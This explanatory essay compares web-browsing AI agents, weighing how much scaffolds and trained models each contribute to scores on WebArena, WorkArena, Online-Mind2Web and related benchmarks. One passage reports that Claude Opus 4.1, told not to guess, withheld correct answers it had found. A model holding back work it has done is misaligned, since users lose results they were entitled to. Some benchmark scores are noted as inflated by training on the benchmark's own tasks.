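Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues also examined how GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled one L2 task, ordering six laptops with certain software. GPT-4o tried to set the quantity by clicking "6" in a drop-down list. The click failed because GenericAgent has a separate command for choosing an option. At the next step, the model relied on its earlier reasoning, treated the quantity as already set to six, and ordered a single laptop.

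Claude had a similar problem when it clicked a checkbox for Adobe Acrobat and nothing happened. It worked out that a label was intercepting the click, found the label in the page outline, clicked it and completed the order.

A better scaffold could have prevented GPT-4o's failure. AgentOccam lets a model choose a drop-down option with one click, which is what GPT-4o tried to do. But this aid saves at most a step or two for a model that notices a failed action and tries another way. Developers also have to foresee each problem before they can build an aid for it, whereas a model that recovers from errors can deal with problems nobody foresaw. Two traces can only illustrate this argument.

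A larger example is *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025), in which a Microsoft team used two agents to generate training data. An orchestrator made the plans and a second agent operated the browser. After every action, the orchestrator filled in a checklist, which included whether the action had worked, whether the agent was repeating itself, and whether it was about to do something irreversible. The browser agent's most frequent failure was getting stuck in a loop, and two of the checks were there to catch this.

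The next year Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, replaced the arrangement with a single agent running on GPT-5.4. Success on Online-Mind2Web rose from 67% to 83%. One of their reasons was that a single agent let them benefit from each better model without redesigning the supervision around it.

Both the model and the scaffold changed here, so the 16-point gain can't be attributed to either alone. GPT-5.4 might have done even better with an orchestrator. The result does show that an agent can reach 83% without a supervisor. But the new pipeline still has a separate check that rejects runs with repeated or unnecessary steps, so loops had not disappeared entirely.

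### Moving skill into the weights

Developers can also train a model to operate a browser, so that it no longer needs certain aids. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Fara-7B is a small model trained this way.

1. A language model looks at many websites and proposes realistic tasks for them.
2. An existing agent attempts the tasks, and software records each screenshot, thought and action. For Fara-7B, this was the orchestrator and its browser agent.
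3. Other models check the recorded runs and discard the failures. Many runs fail. Of the attempts to find flights, only 3% passed without a commercial browser-hosting service, and 11% with one. A successful run cost about one dollar on average.
4. The new model trains on the successful runs one step at a time. It receives what it would see at that step, and the training adjusts its weights to make the recorded thought and action more likely.

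Fara-7B was trained on 145,000 runs. Its teacher used both screenshots and accessibility trees, but Fara-7B receives only screenshots and outputs the coordinates of a point on the screen.

Gupta, Wolters and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI took a similar approach in *MolmoWeb*. Most of their synthetic runs came from Gemini 3 Flash, which read accessibility trees and picked elements by number. They saved a screenshot at each step and converted the chosen element's number into a position on the screenshot. They added more than 30,000 human demonstrations and millions of exercises in finding a button or answering a question about a screenshot. The finished model receives the task, the current screenshot and its last ten actions.

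On WebVoyager, the Gemini agent completed 74.4% of the tasks alone and 78.5% with a planner and a verifier. MolmoWeb, which has only 8 billion weights, completed 78.2% without the page outline, planner or verifier, roughly matching the most elaborate system used to train it. This result may not hold on other websites, because some of MolmoWeb's training tasks covered the websites used in benchmarks.

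The two approaches handle date pickers differently. Vardanyan's remedy was to give the model numbered references to the cells. In *Surfer-H Meets Holo1*, Andreux, Baldas Skuk and colleagues (2025) kept to screenshots and built practice websites with calendars to train their model, Holo1, because calendars were known to cause web agents trouble.

### Browser-trained models against scaffolded general models

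Awadallah and colleagues compared the trained models with general models running in a scaffold that used labelled screenshots and had no orchestrator. They ran the general models and the Fara family themselves and took the other scores from official releases or leaderboards.

| Agent | Kind | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | General model, labelled screenshots | 79.3% | 55.4% |
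| GPT-5 | General model, labelled screenshots | 90.6% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI Operator | Browser-trained | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| Fara-7B | Browser-trained | 73.5% | 34.1% |
| MolmoWeb (8B) | Browser-trained | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| Fara1.5-9B | Browser-trained | 86.6% | 63.4% |
| Fara1.5-27B | Browser-trained | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Single agent that generated Fara1.5's training data | 93.4% | 83.4% |

*WebChallenger* lists OpenAI's computer-use agent, on which the product Operator is built, at 61.3% on Online-Mind2Web and 58.1% on WebArena. OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained the model, so these scores cannot show which part of the training mattered.

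The first small models, Fara-7B and MolmoWeb, did far worse than GPT-5 on Online-Mind2Web. Fara1.5-27B later beat GPT-5 by 14.6 points on that benchmark but scored slightly lower on WebVoyager. GPT-5 also led on WebTailBench, which the Microsoft team behind Fara built to cover kinds of task that other benchmarks neglect. GPT-5 completed 45.1% of those tasks and Fara1.5-27B completed 40.2%.

These comparisons change the model and the scaffold together. Awadallah and colleagues isolated the model's effect better by training three sizes of Fara1.5 on the same data and running them in the same format. Going from 4 billion to 27 billion weights raised the score on Online-Mind2Web from 57.3% to 72.3%.

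They also took one 9-billion-weight model, Qwen3.5, and varied only the training data. After a little practice on other websites, it completed 73.4% of the tasks on four WebVoyager sites. Adding practice on imitations of the four sites raised this to 83.4%, and the full Fara1.5 training raised it to 89.8%. Training on the imitations gave the model knowledge of those sites, which a scaffold might otherwise have supplied as persistent memory.

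Skills learned this way can be narrow. Fara-7B, which had trained only on the open web, completed 18.8% of the tasks on six sites that imitate services such as email and calendars. Fara1.5-9B, which had practised on those sites, completed 71.8% of a separate set of tasks there. GPT-5.4, the agent that had produced the practice runs, completed 79.4%.

### The highest scores of 2026

Steel.dev's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard has higher scores than any in the table. It lists GPT-5.4 with its built-in computer use at 93.0%, as reported by OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called Agent Browser Protocol at 90.5%. Browser Use, a company that sells browser agents, reports 97.0% for its own system.

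These are excellent scores, but it is hard to tell how much the model and the scaffold each contributed. GPT-5.4 scores 93.0% on this leaderboard but 83.4% in the test by Awadallah and colleagues. Part of that 9.6-point difference may come from the scaffold. Awadallah and colleagues barred their agent from using a complicated web address to jump to a result, because their small model could not have learned to do the same. Part may also come from the grading. Steel.dev warns that OpenAI and Browser Use relied on different judges, so their scores are not directly comparable.

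### The size of the gap depends on the models

The 52.1-point gap in the GenericAgent results is between one of the weakest models of 2024 and one of the strongest of 2025. Other pairs in the same table are much closer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini were 0.3 points apart on L1, and GPT-5 nano scored 4.9 points below GPT-4o despite being a year newer. A developer who could only afford small models would have seen much less progress than the 52.1-point gap suggests.

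The gap between two models also varies by benchmark. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 29.0 points on WorkArena L2, but by only 5.6 points on Online-Mind2Web (42.3% to 36.7%), according to *SeeAct*, the page for that scaffold on Princeton's HAL leaderboard. GPT-5 scored 57.7% on Online-Mind2Web in the labelled-screenshot agent, so the SeeAct scaffold may be lowering both models' scores.

GenericAgent seems to limit models' scores on MiniWoB, a collection of 125 small practice pages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 69.8% of the runs, Claude Sonnet 4 70.7%, GPT-5 mini 71.0% and GPT-5 71.5%. These scores are within 2 points of each other, although the same models differed by up to 30 points on WorkArena L2. One plausible reason is that GenericAgent gave the models text but no picture of the page, though faulty tasks would limit scores in the same way.

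A plain scaffold can also make a weaker model look less capable than it is. WebChallenger includes a direct test on 165 WebArena tasks.

| Scaffold | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | GLM-4-32B | 19.4% |
| WebChallenger | GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% |
| WebChallenger | GLM-4-32B | 58.8% |
| WebChallenger | GPT-5 | 68.7% |

Moving to the better scaffold raised GLM-4-32B's score by 39.4 points. Replacing GLM-4-32B with GPT-5 in that scaffold added only 9.9 more, with a standard error of about five points. On WorkArena L1, GLM-4-32B in WebChallenger scored 70.9%, 8.2 points below GPT-5 in GenericAgent but far above every 2024 model on that benchmark. It also beat a Qwen3.5-9B model that other researchers had trained for web tasks, which scored 51.5%.

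WebChallenger explores each website beforehand and calls the model several times per step, so some of its advantage comes from extra preparation and computation. The choice of model also still matters within this scaffold, since GPT-5 finished 22.0 points ahead of GPT-4o-mini.

### A browser-trained model still has a scaffold

Awadallah and colleagues describe Fara1.5 as a model with no external scaffold, meaning it has no page outline or supervisor. The software around it still shortens each web address to 100 characters, offers 17 commands and keeps the three latest screenshots, a number the team chose after trying several. One command stores a fact for later, much like AgentOccam's `note`, so at least one hand-built aid remained after the move to a trained model.

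Other aids also help. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding controls on high-resolution screens, Fara1.5-9B's accuracy rose from 58.0% when it worked from the whole screenshot to 66.2% when it first chose a region for the scaffold to enlarge. Gupta and colleagues gave MolmoWeb four attempts at each task and used a judge to pick the best. They report that success on Online-Mind2Web rose from 35.3% to 60.5%, with roughly four times the computation.

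Training fits a model to the format it is trained on. Surfer-H, the agent that runs Holo1, has one part that chooses actions, one that finds the target on the screen and one that checks the final answer. Andreux and colleagues trained Holo1 for all three jobs, with the same kinds of notes and recent screenshots that Surfer-H provides. They report 92.2% on WebVoyager, but the training data included successful runs on that benchmark's 643 tasks. The score therefore reflects training on the benchmark's tasks as well as the fit between model and scaffold, and is poor evidence of how Holo1 would do in another agent.

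Training also makes it harder to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. MolmoWeb was trained on runs that a planner, a verifier and a reader of accessibility trees helped produce, yet its score is credited to the model. If a company improves its scaffold, trains a model on the resulting runs and then discards the scaffold, the whole gain will seem to come from the model.

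## The view that model and scaffold must be matched

Some researchers think that the value of a scaffold and the value of a model depend on each other. A scaffold that raises one model's success rate may lower another's. Zhou and colleagues found a small case of this in WebArena, where removing one sentence from the prompt helped GPT-4 and hurt GPT-3.5.

A scaffold can help some models more than others. If it helps some models and hurts others, no scaffold is best for every model, and a ranking of models in one scaffold may not hold in another. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found such reversals and concluded that "optimal agent design requires carefully matching models to scaffolds".

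### SeeAct and Browser-Use on the same 300 tasks

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a Princeton project that runs many combinations of model and scaffold through shared testing software. For Online-Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues used two scaffolds from earlier work.

SeeAct relies mainly on vision. The model looks at a screenshot, describes the next action in words, and then picks the matching element from a list of candidates. Browser-Use relies more on the structure of the page. It numbers the elements a person could click or type into and lists them for the model, which replies with a structured list of commands. The prompts differ too, so the comparison cannot show which difference between the scaffolds matters.

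Ten model settings ran in both scaffolds. "Low", "medium" and "high" refer to how much reasoning the model may do before it answers.

| Model setting | SeeAct | Browser-Use | SeeAct's lead in points | Cost in SeeAct | Cost in Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 medium | 42.3% | 32.0% | +10.3 | $171 | $736 |
| o3 medium | 39.0% | 29.0% | +10.0 | $259 | $372 |
| o4-mini high | 32.0% | 20.0% | +12.0 | $229 | $298 |
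| o4-mini low | 31.7% | 18.3% | +13.3 | $162 | $201 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3% | 36.3% | −6.0 | $271 | $237 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | 40.0% | −3.3 | $246 | $1,577 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 high | 36.7% | 39.3% | −2.7 | $326 | $1,610 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | 38.3% | −10.0 | $292 | $926 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet high | 30.3% | 39.3% | −9.0 | $368 | $1,152 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7% | 29.0% | −2.3 | $5 | $9 |
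| **Mean** | **33.4%** | **32.2%** | **+1.2** | | |

Switching the scaffold moved a model's score up or down by 7.9 points on average, while two randomly chosen settings within the same scaffold differed by 7.6 points on average. For a developer using one of these agents, changing the scaffold therefore mattered about as much as changing the model. But the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so SeeAct led by only 1.2 points overall.

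The ranking of the models also changed. GPT-5 came first in SeeAct and sixth in Browser-Use, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extra reasoning came ninth in SeeAct and fourth in Browser-Use. GPT-5 was 14.0 points ahead of that Claude model in SeeAct but 6.3 points behind it in Browser-Use.

According to a notice dated 5 October 2026 on HAL's leaderboard page, some of the listed costs are exactly twice the true figure and others are correct, so the ratio between any two could be off by a factor of two. Even allowing for this error, Claude Sonnet 4 cost at least three times as much in Browser-Use as in SeeAct and scored 3.3 points higher. The more accurate scaffold for a model may therefore be a poor choice on a limited budget.

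### Splitting each score into parts

A standard way to separate the effects is to write each score as a sum:

yₘₛ = μ + αₘ + βₛ + γₘₛ

Here yₘₛ is the success rate of model m in scaffold s, and μ is the mean of all the success rates. The main effect of a model, αₘ, is its mean across the scaffolds minus μ. The main effect of a scaffold, βₛ, is its mean across the models minus μ. The remainder, γₘₛ, is positive when a model and a scaffold do better together than their main effects alone would imply.

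For GPT-5 in SeeAct, this gives

42.33 = 32.78 + 4.38 + 0.62 + 4.55

GPT-5 was 4.38 points better than the average model, and SeeAct was 0.62 points better than the average scaffold. Combining the two added another 4.55 points. Browser-Use was 0.62 points worse than the average scaffold, and combining it with GPT-5 subtracted 4.55 points, for a score of 32.0.

To compare the three kinds of effect across the whole table, square them and add them up:

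Σ(yₘₛ − μ)² = 2Σαₘ² + 10Σβₛ² + Σγₘₛ²

The 2 and the 10 appear because each model has two scores and each scaffold has ten. With HAL's scores, the equation becomes 814 = 429 + 8 + 377. The model's main effect accounts for 53% of the variance, the scaffold's for 1%, and the remainder for 46%.

The 1% understates how much the scaffold matters because it excludes the scaffold's interaction with the model. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which applies this kind of decomposition to agents doing medical tasks, defines the scaffold's share as its main effect plus the interaction. By that definition, the scaffold's share in HAL's table is 47%. But the interaction depends equally on the model, and adding it to the model's share instead would raise that share to 99%. Readers therefore need to know how the interaction was counted to interpret either percentage.

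### How much of the remainder is noise

HAL ran each combination once, so the remainder mixes the interaction with noise. If a score is the average of n independent tasks with success rate p, the variance due to noise is p(1 − p)/n. With 300 tasks and HAL's success rates, this variance averages about 7.2 squared percentage points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points per score.

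Noise adds about 7.2 to a sum of squares for each independent way its terms can vary. The ten model effects must add up to zero, so they can vary in nine independent ways. The remainder can also vary in nine, and the two scaffold effects in one.

| Source | Sum of squares | Share | Expected from noise alone | Share after subtracting noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 429 | 53% | 65 | 45% |
| Scaffold | 8 | 1% | 7 | 0% |
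| Remainder | 377 | 46% | 65 | 38% |
| Noise | | | | 17% |

The remainder is nearly six times as large as noise would make it, which would happen by chance less than one time in a million. The scaffold's main effect is about the size that noise would produce if the two scaffolds were equally good on average.

The true noise may be even smaller, because the formula treats every run as a fresh sample of tasks, while all 20 runs used the same 300. Three of the models ran at two levels of reasoning in both scaffolds, which makes six pairs of nearly identical agents. The scores within a pair differ by 0.9 points on average and never by more than 2.0. If each score had a standard error of 2.7 points, larger differences would be normal.

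This method cannot detect problems that affected a whole run, though. Websites change from week to week, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that an agent can fail silently when a provider limits its requests, which the grader then counts as a wrong answer. The six pairs make a one-off fault a less likely explanation, since it would probably have affected only one member of a pair. But a fault that recurred whenever a certain model ran in a certain scaffold would look exactly like an interaction.

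### The model's 53% is weaker than it looks

The observed split of 53% for the model, 1% for the scaffold and 46% for the remainder is not far from what chance would produce. If someone shuffled the 20 scores at random among the cells, the model's main effect would still account for 47% of the variance on average, because averaging over only two scaffolds leaves so much of the randomness in each score. The remainder would also account for 47%, and the scaffold for 5%.

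The two columns are also barely correlated (0.07), so a model's score in SeeAct was almost useless for predicting its score in Browser-Use. With only ten settings, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed HAL's results task by task and came to much the same conclusion. They define inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how far two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models. When there are many tasks, it is roughly

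σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₛ)

where σ²ₘ is the variance of the differences between models that persist across scaffolds, and σ²ₘₛ is the variance of the interaction. A value of 1 means that every scaffold ranks the models alike, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Online-Mind2Web had the lowest value of HAL's nine benchmarks, at 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The highest was 0.852, on a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers.

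Adding tasks to Online-Mind2Web would barely make its ranking of models more reliable. Hardy and colleagues estimate a reliability of 0.148 with the current tasks and 0.153 with infinitely many, because more tasks only measure the same two scaffolds more precisely. Rankings of complete agents, meaning fixed combinations of model and scaffold, were much more reliable, with a reliability of at least 0.935 across the nine benchmarks. A company choosing between finished agents can therefore trust these leaderboards much more than a company choosing a model for its own scaffold can.

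### Which models did better in SeeAct

Kapoor and colleagues report that OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct and Anthropic's Claude models did better in Browser-Use. GPT-4.1 is an exception, scoring 6.0 points lower in SeeAct than in Browser-Use, while OpenAI's other four settings scored 10 to 13 points higher. GPT-4.1's 6-point difference could be noise, but it is about 17 points from the differences for the other settings. That is roughly four standard errors, so GPT-4.1 almost certainly behaves differently from the other OpenAI settings.

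OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did better in SeeAct, and all the other models did better in Browser-Use. This split accounts for 92% of the remainder in HAL's table, compared with 60% for a split between OpenAI and the other companies. The 8% it leaves unexplained is no larger than noise. But it is easy to find a good split after seeing the results, and the ten settings come from only seven models. Reasoning in general cannot explain the split, since the Claude models did better in Browser-Use even at the high setting.

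The mismatch may have a technical cause. HAL's agents called OpenAI's models through an older interface, and Kapoor and colleagues note that a newer one can handle structured output better for some tasks. Browser-Use requires structured output, so the older interface might have held back OpenAI's reasoning models there. If so, the mismatch would affect anyone using that software, but an update would remove it.

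Results from AssistantBench make it unlikely that o3 and GPT-5 are completely incompatible with Browser-Use. Kapoor and colleagues ran 33 of the benchmark's web research tasks in that scaffold, and o3 (38.8%) and GPT-5 (35.2%) scored highest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had beaten both on Online-Mind2Web in the same scaffold, scored 16.7%. Its low score may be partly because agents on AssistantBench are instructed not to guess, which led Claude Opus 4.1, for example, to withhold correct answers it had found.

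So a good match on one benchmark may not be a good match on another. Hardy and colleagues' estimates across all nine benchmarks support this, though with wide margins of error. On their scale, the part of the interaction between model and scaffold that persists across benchmarks has a standard deviation of 0.36, compared with 0.55 for the part specific to one benchmark. Differences between models that persist across benchmarks have a standard deviation of 0.78. A developer who reads that Claude suits Browser-Use should therefore test the pairing on their own tasks.

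### What a third scaffold would do to the result

HAL's two scaffolds were equally good on average, but that may not hold for other scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, o3 and GPT-5 each scored at least 15 points higher in the labelled-screenshot scaffold that Awadallah and colleagues used than in SeeAct, and about 26 points higher than in Browser-Use. Different dates and grading may explain some of this. Even so, adding a third scaffold of that quality to HAL's table would probably raise the scaffold's main effect from 1% to a substantial level.

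The gap between these two models also barely changed with the scaffold. GPT-5 led o3 by 2.3 points in the labelled-screenshot scaffold, 3.3 in SeeAct and 3.0 in Browser-Use, so someone choosing between them could have tested them in any of the three and reached the same answer. The case for matching therefore depends on comparing models of different kinds.

WebChallenger's score of 51.0% on Online-Mind2Web is also higher than every score in HAL's table, but people graded its runs by hand. OSU NLP, the research group that maintains the benchmark, keeps separate leaderboards for human and automatic grading, so WebChallenger's score should not be compared with HAL's.

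### Smaller interactions in other fields

The interaction is not always this large. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) studies agents that write software. Among models run in at least two scaffolds, and scaffolds run with at least two models, it attributes 81% of the variance in ability to the model, 14% to the scaffold and 5% to the particular pair. Scaffold rankings still sometimes reversed from one model to another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in a scaffold from the company EPAM, but GPT-4o reached only 26% in that scaffold, compared with 38% to 39% in two others.

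These percentages depend on which models are in the sample. If the sample ranges from very weak models to very strong ones, the model will account for a large share, whatever the scaffolds are like. HAL's ten settings were all fairly close in strength, so the interaction between model and scaffold can account for a larger share. Matching probably matters most when a developer has already narrowed the choice to a few good models.

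*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on customer-service tasks, changing only the scaffold setting. GPT-4o's success rate varied by up to 26.7 points. One scaffold was the worst for all three models, which supports an ordinary main effect. Another, which adds worked examples to the prompt, tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from one task to three, so this is weak evidence for matching.

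### How WebChallenger works

*WebChallenger* (June 2026) argues for the scaffold view. It is useful here because it varies the model and the scaffold separately, and because its scaffold suits small models unusually well.

WebChallenger's code first splits a page into sections, such as a menu, a search form or a table of orders. It works down through the page's nested HTML and stops at any piece that is small enough or has the tag of a natural unit, like a form or table. Four or more similar pieces in a row, such as products in a list of results, become one list section. A model then writes a one-sentence summary of each section.

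At each step, the backbone model reads these summaries and selects the sections that look relevant. It then reads those sections in full, one at a time, and takes notes. It goes through long lists 25 items at a time and can stop once it has found what it needs. Finally, it condenses the notes into a paragraph, which becomes the observation for that step and stays in the history. In the earlier example of a customer cancelling an order, the model could read only the table of orders and skip the surrounding menus and adverts.

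The agent also explores every website before it attempts any tasks there. Starting from the home page, it clicks on links and menus and records where each one leads, up to 75 elements per page and 500 pages per site. It avoids buttons that might change something, such as those for saving or deleting. The resulting map of the site serves as persistent memory. During a task, the agent can jump straight to bookmarked pages, and it has a record of what is inside a menu before opening it.

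The third part is a set of compound actions, each combining several browser operations. For example, filling in a form counts as one action, in which the model chooses the fields, supplies a value for each and reviews the result. The model selects actions by number from a list because the paper found this more reliable for small open models than the usual way of calling tools.

All of this breaks one hard decision into many easy ones. The average prompt is only 1,850 tokens long, which suits a small model that handles long prompts poorly. But this approach requires many more calls, and WebChallenger used about 285,000 tokens per task, roughly ten times as many as AgentOccam. According to the paper, this makes the scaffold expensive to run with the most capable models, so on cost it suits a cheap model better.

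### Changing the model and the scaffold

The paper tested its swaps on a 165-task subset of WebArena. It started from GLM-4-32B in WebChallenger and replaced the scaffold once and the model twice.

| Site | GLM-4-32B in GenericAgent | GPT-4o-mini in WebChallenger | GLM-4-32B in WebChallenger | GPT-5 in WebChallenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 19.5% | 36.9% | 56.5% | 60.9% |
| Forum | 23.8% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
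| Code hosting | 28.1% | 43.7% | 65.5% | 70.8% |
| Map | 16.1% | 51.6% | 45.1% | 74.2% |
| Shop's back office | 11.4% | 51.4% | 60.0% | 70.6% |
| **All** | **19.4%** | **46.7%** | **58.8%** | **68.7%** |

GLM-4-32B's 39.4-point gain from the better scaffold is about seven or eight standard errors. The gain appears on every site and is largest in the shop's back office, where the agent must handle complicated forms and filters.

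The model effect varies more across sites. GPT-5 beat GLM-4-32B by 9.9 points overall, but more than half of that came from the map site, and the two had the same score on the forum. GPT-4o-mini trailed GLM-4-32B by 12.1 points overall but did slightly better than it on the map site. Each site has only 21 to 46 tasks, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### What each component contributed

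*WebChallenger* also reports an ablation with GLM-4-32B that removes one component at a time from the full agent.

| Version | Success rate | Change in points | Steps per task | Tokens per prompt | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 58.8% | | 7.2 | 1,850 | 47.0 million |
| Without the site map | 51.2% | −7.6 | 7.3 | 1,781 | 48.1 million |
| Without compound actions | 49.1% | −9.7 | 9.9 | 2,109 | 64.9 million |
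| Without section-by-section reading | 41.2% | −17.6 | 11.3 | 8,793 | 36.0 million |

Replacing section-by-section reading with a single prompt containing the page's complete accessibility tree and all available actions produced the largest loss, 17.6 points. This change also reduced the history to a bare list of earlier actions, so the loss reflects changes to both the observation and the history. It is about three standard errors, while the losses of 9.7 and 7.6 points are each under two, so the order of those two could easily be chance.

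The benefit of each part varied from site to site. Removing the compound actions lowered the score by 20.0 points in the shop's back office. Removing the site map lowered the score by about 13 points in the shop and 12 on the code-hosting site. It did not lower the score on the forum, and it raised the score on the map site by one task.

The three components may not explain all of WebChallenger's 39.4-point advantage over GenericAgent. The losses from removing each one separately add up to 34.9 points, which is close, but the paper did not test an agent with all three removed. The ablation also leaves some other features in place, including one that fixes a problem with WebArena, whose sites imitate real ones. A model that reads a request about Reddit may see an unfamiliar local address and try to open the real Reddit, which ruins the run. WebChallenger prevents this by showing the model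 the real site's address and translating it back for the browser. If GenericAgent ran without this fix, part of the 39.4 points comes from repairing a problem with the test.

### The missing combinations

The matching view is about how the scaffold effect differs between models, so testing it requires running at least two models in both scaffolds. *WebChallenger* ran only GLM-4-32B in both. It did not run GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5 in GenericAgent on its 165 tasks, so their scaffold effects are unknown.

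Older results suggest what the missing scores would be. If the scaffold added 39.4 points to every model, GPT-5 would score only 29.3% in GenericAgent. That is hard to believe, because GPT-4o already reached 31.4% in GenericAgent on the full WebArena in 2024, and GPT-5 led GPT-4o by 33.6 points on WorkArena L1. GPT-5 would probably score much higher than 29.3% and so gain much less than 39.4 points from switching to WebChallenger.

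GPT-4o-mini scored 17.4% with GenericAgent on the full WebArena. Its 46.7% is about 29 points higher, a gain 10 points smaller than GLM-4-32B's. The standard error is about six points, and GPT-4o-mini's two scores cover different sets of tasks, so the 10-point gap could easily reflect no real difference.

An interaction between model and scaffold thus seems very likely here, but it is milder than the one in HAL's table. WebChallenger probably helps all three models, but by different amounts. Nothing in these results suggests that a developer using GPT-5 should prefer GenericAgent, except to save money. The results support the claim that how much a scaffold helps depends on the model, but not the stronger claim that which scaffold is best depends on the model.

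The ablation has the same gap because it used only GLM-4-32B. It does not show whether GPT-5 would also gain 17.6 points from section-by-section reading. A model that can handle a prompt of 8,793 tokens might lose far fewer points without it.

### Why advance exploration complicates the comparison

Some of WebChallenger's lead over GenericAgent comes from having mapped each site in advance, but most of the scaffold effect remains when neither agent has seen the site before. In the ablation without the map, WebChallenger still completed 51.2% of the tasks, 31.8 points more than GenericAgent.

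The value of the map also depends on how often someone returns to a site. WebArena has 812 tasks on six sites, so exploring each site once serves more than a hundred tasks. Online-Mind2Web has about two tasks per site, but the agent could explore each site for up to an hour beforehand. Exploring for that long would make sense for an office worker who uses the same few sites every day, but hardly for someone ordering a gift from an unfamiliar shop.

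The map also makes it harder to separate the backbone model from the rest of the system. Its summaries come from a model, and in most runs a second, smaller model reads the images. If the runs with GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini used a map that other models had written, they replaced only some of the system's models. GPT-5's lead might have been larger if it had written the map itself.

### Why the two experiments disagree

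The average scaffold effect was 1.2 points in HAL's experiment and 39.4 in WebChallenger's. Part of the difference comes from averaging, since HAL's figure combines positive and negative effects across ten settings, while WebChallenger's comes from a single model. But the largest effect in any one HAL setting was 13.3 points, so averaging cannot explain most of the difference.

The choice of scaffolds probably explains more of the difference between the two studies. Kapoor and colleagues compared two established web agents, while *WebChallenger* compared its own elaborate agent with a deliberately minimal one. Switching from a minimal scaffold to an elaborate one will have a large effect. When the scaffolds are of similar quality, the average effect will be small, and any remaining differences will mostly depend on which model suits which scaffold.

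GLM-4-32B was also unusually likely to benefit from scaffolding. GPT-4o-mini and GLM-4-32B had similar scores in GenericAgent (17.4% and 19.4%, on different sets of tasks), but GLM-4-32B did 12.1 points better in WebChallenger. HAL's ten settings included no small open model that might have shown the same effect.

The websites also differ. WebArena has a few stable sites, which suits an agent that maps them in advance, whereas HAL's agents worked on 136 live sites they had not explored. Computation is another possible cause, because WebChallenger makes many model calls per step and GenericAgent normally makes one.

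Running GLM-4-32B, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in all four scaffolds on the same tasks would separate some of these explanations. Kapoor and colleagues report that an evaluation on Online-Mind2Web costs over $450 on average, so running each of the 12 combinations once would cost about $5,400, or perhaps half that if HAL's accounting error affected most of the runs.

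## Does a shorter description of the page still help?

Most scaffolds shorten a web page before passing it to the model. This was necessary at first because a full page did not fit in the context windows of 2023 models. Later models could fit a full page, but developers kept shortening pages to save money and because they expected the irrelevant parts to distract the model.

In April 2026 Enomoto and colleagues tested that expectation on 15 model settings. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better with full HTML than with an accessibility tree about an eighth as long, but most of the open models did worse with the HTML. This is the clearest case so far of a scaffold choice that helps some models and harms others, although the experiment used only one website.

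### Scoring every element

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) collected pages from real websites, with an average of 1,135 elements per page. Its agent, MindAct, used a second, much smaller model to shorten the pages.

1. Fixed rules remove elements that are invisible or carry little meaning, which leaves 580 on average.
2. A model with 86 million weights reads each remaining element alongside the task and the earlier actions, and gives it a score. The scaffold keeps the 50 highest.
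3. The main model receives these in groups of five, each with the option of choosing none. The chosen elements go into new groups until only one is left.

On websites that also appeared in its training data, the largest version got both the element and the action right in 52.0% of steps. The generating baseline worked from the same 50 candidates, so the experiment does not show how much the shortening itself helped.

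Shortening the page can remove the element the agent needs. The right element was among the 50 kept at 88.9% of steps on familiar websites and at about 85% on new ones. A task took about seven actions. If the losses were independent, the right element would be kept at all seven steps in only 44% of tasks on familiar sites, so even a perfect main model would fail more than half of them.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prune4Web*, replaced the scoring model with a small program. A planner looks at a screenshot and writes the next sub-task, such as "Find the destination field". A model then turns the sub-task into keywords, each with a weight, and the scaffold inserts them into a fixed template that scores every element e:

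score(e) = Σ w · α · β

The sum runs over all matches between a keyword and a piece of the element's text, and w is the keyword's weight. The factor α is larger for an exact match than for a partial one, and β is larger for visible text than for a hidden label or a technical attribute. The 20 highest-scoring elements go to the model that chooses the action. The candidate list becomes 25 to 50 times shorter, and no model has to read the whole page.

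Given the correct sub-task, a small trained model picked the right element 88.3% of the time from the program's shortlist and 46.8% of the time from the original HTML. GPT-4o reached 80.7% with the shortlist and 70.8% when it did the filtering itself.

On live websites, having the program make the shortlist instead of the model barely helped. GPT-4o scored 42.1% either way, while GPT-4o-mini rose from 26.3% to 31.6%. Zhang and colleagues describe 30 tasks, but all their percentages fit 19 tasks, which would mean GPT-4o-mini completed six instead of five.

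### Selecting lines

An accessibility tree is already a shortened version of the page, and some scaffolds shorten it further. *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) numbers the lines of the tree and gives them to a cheap model together with the task. The model returns the ranges of lines to keep, and the scaffold deletes the rest, leaving a note of how many lines it removed. The model's instructions are to keep a line when in doubt.

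| Main model | Benchmark | Full tree | GPT-4.1-mini selects lines | GPT-5-mini selects lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | WorkArena L1 | 53.6% | 51.5% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | WebArena | 36.5% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
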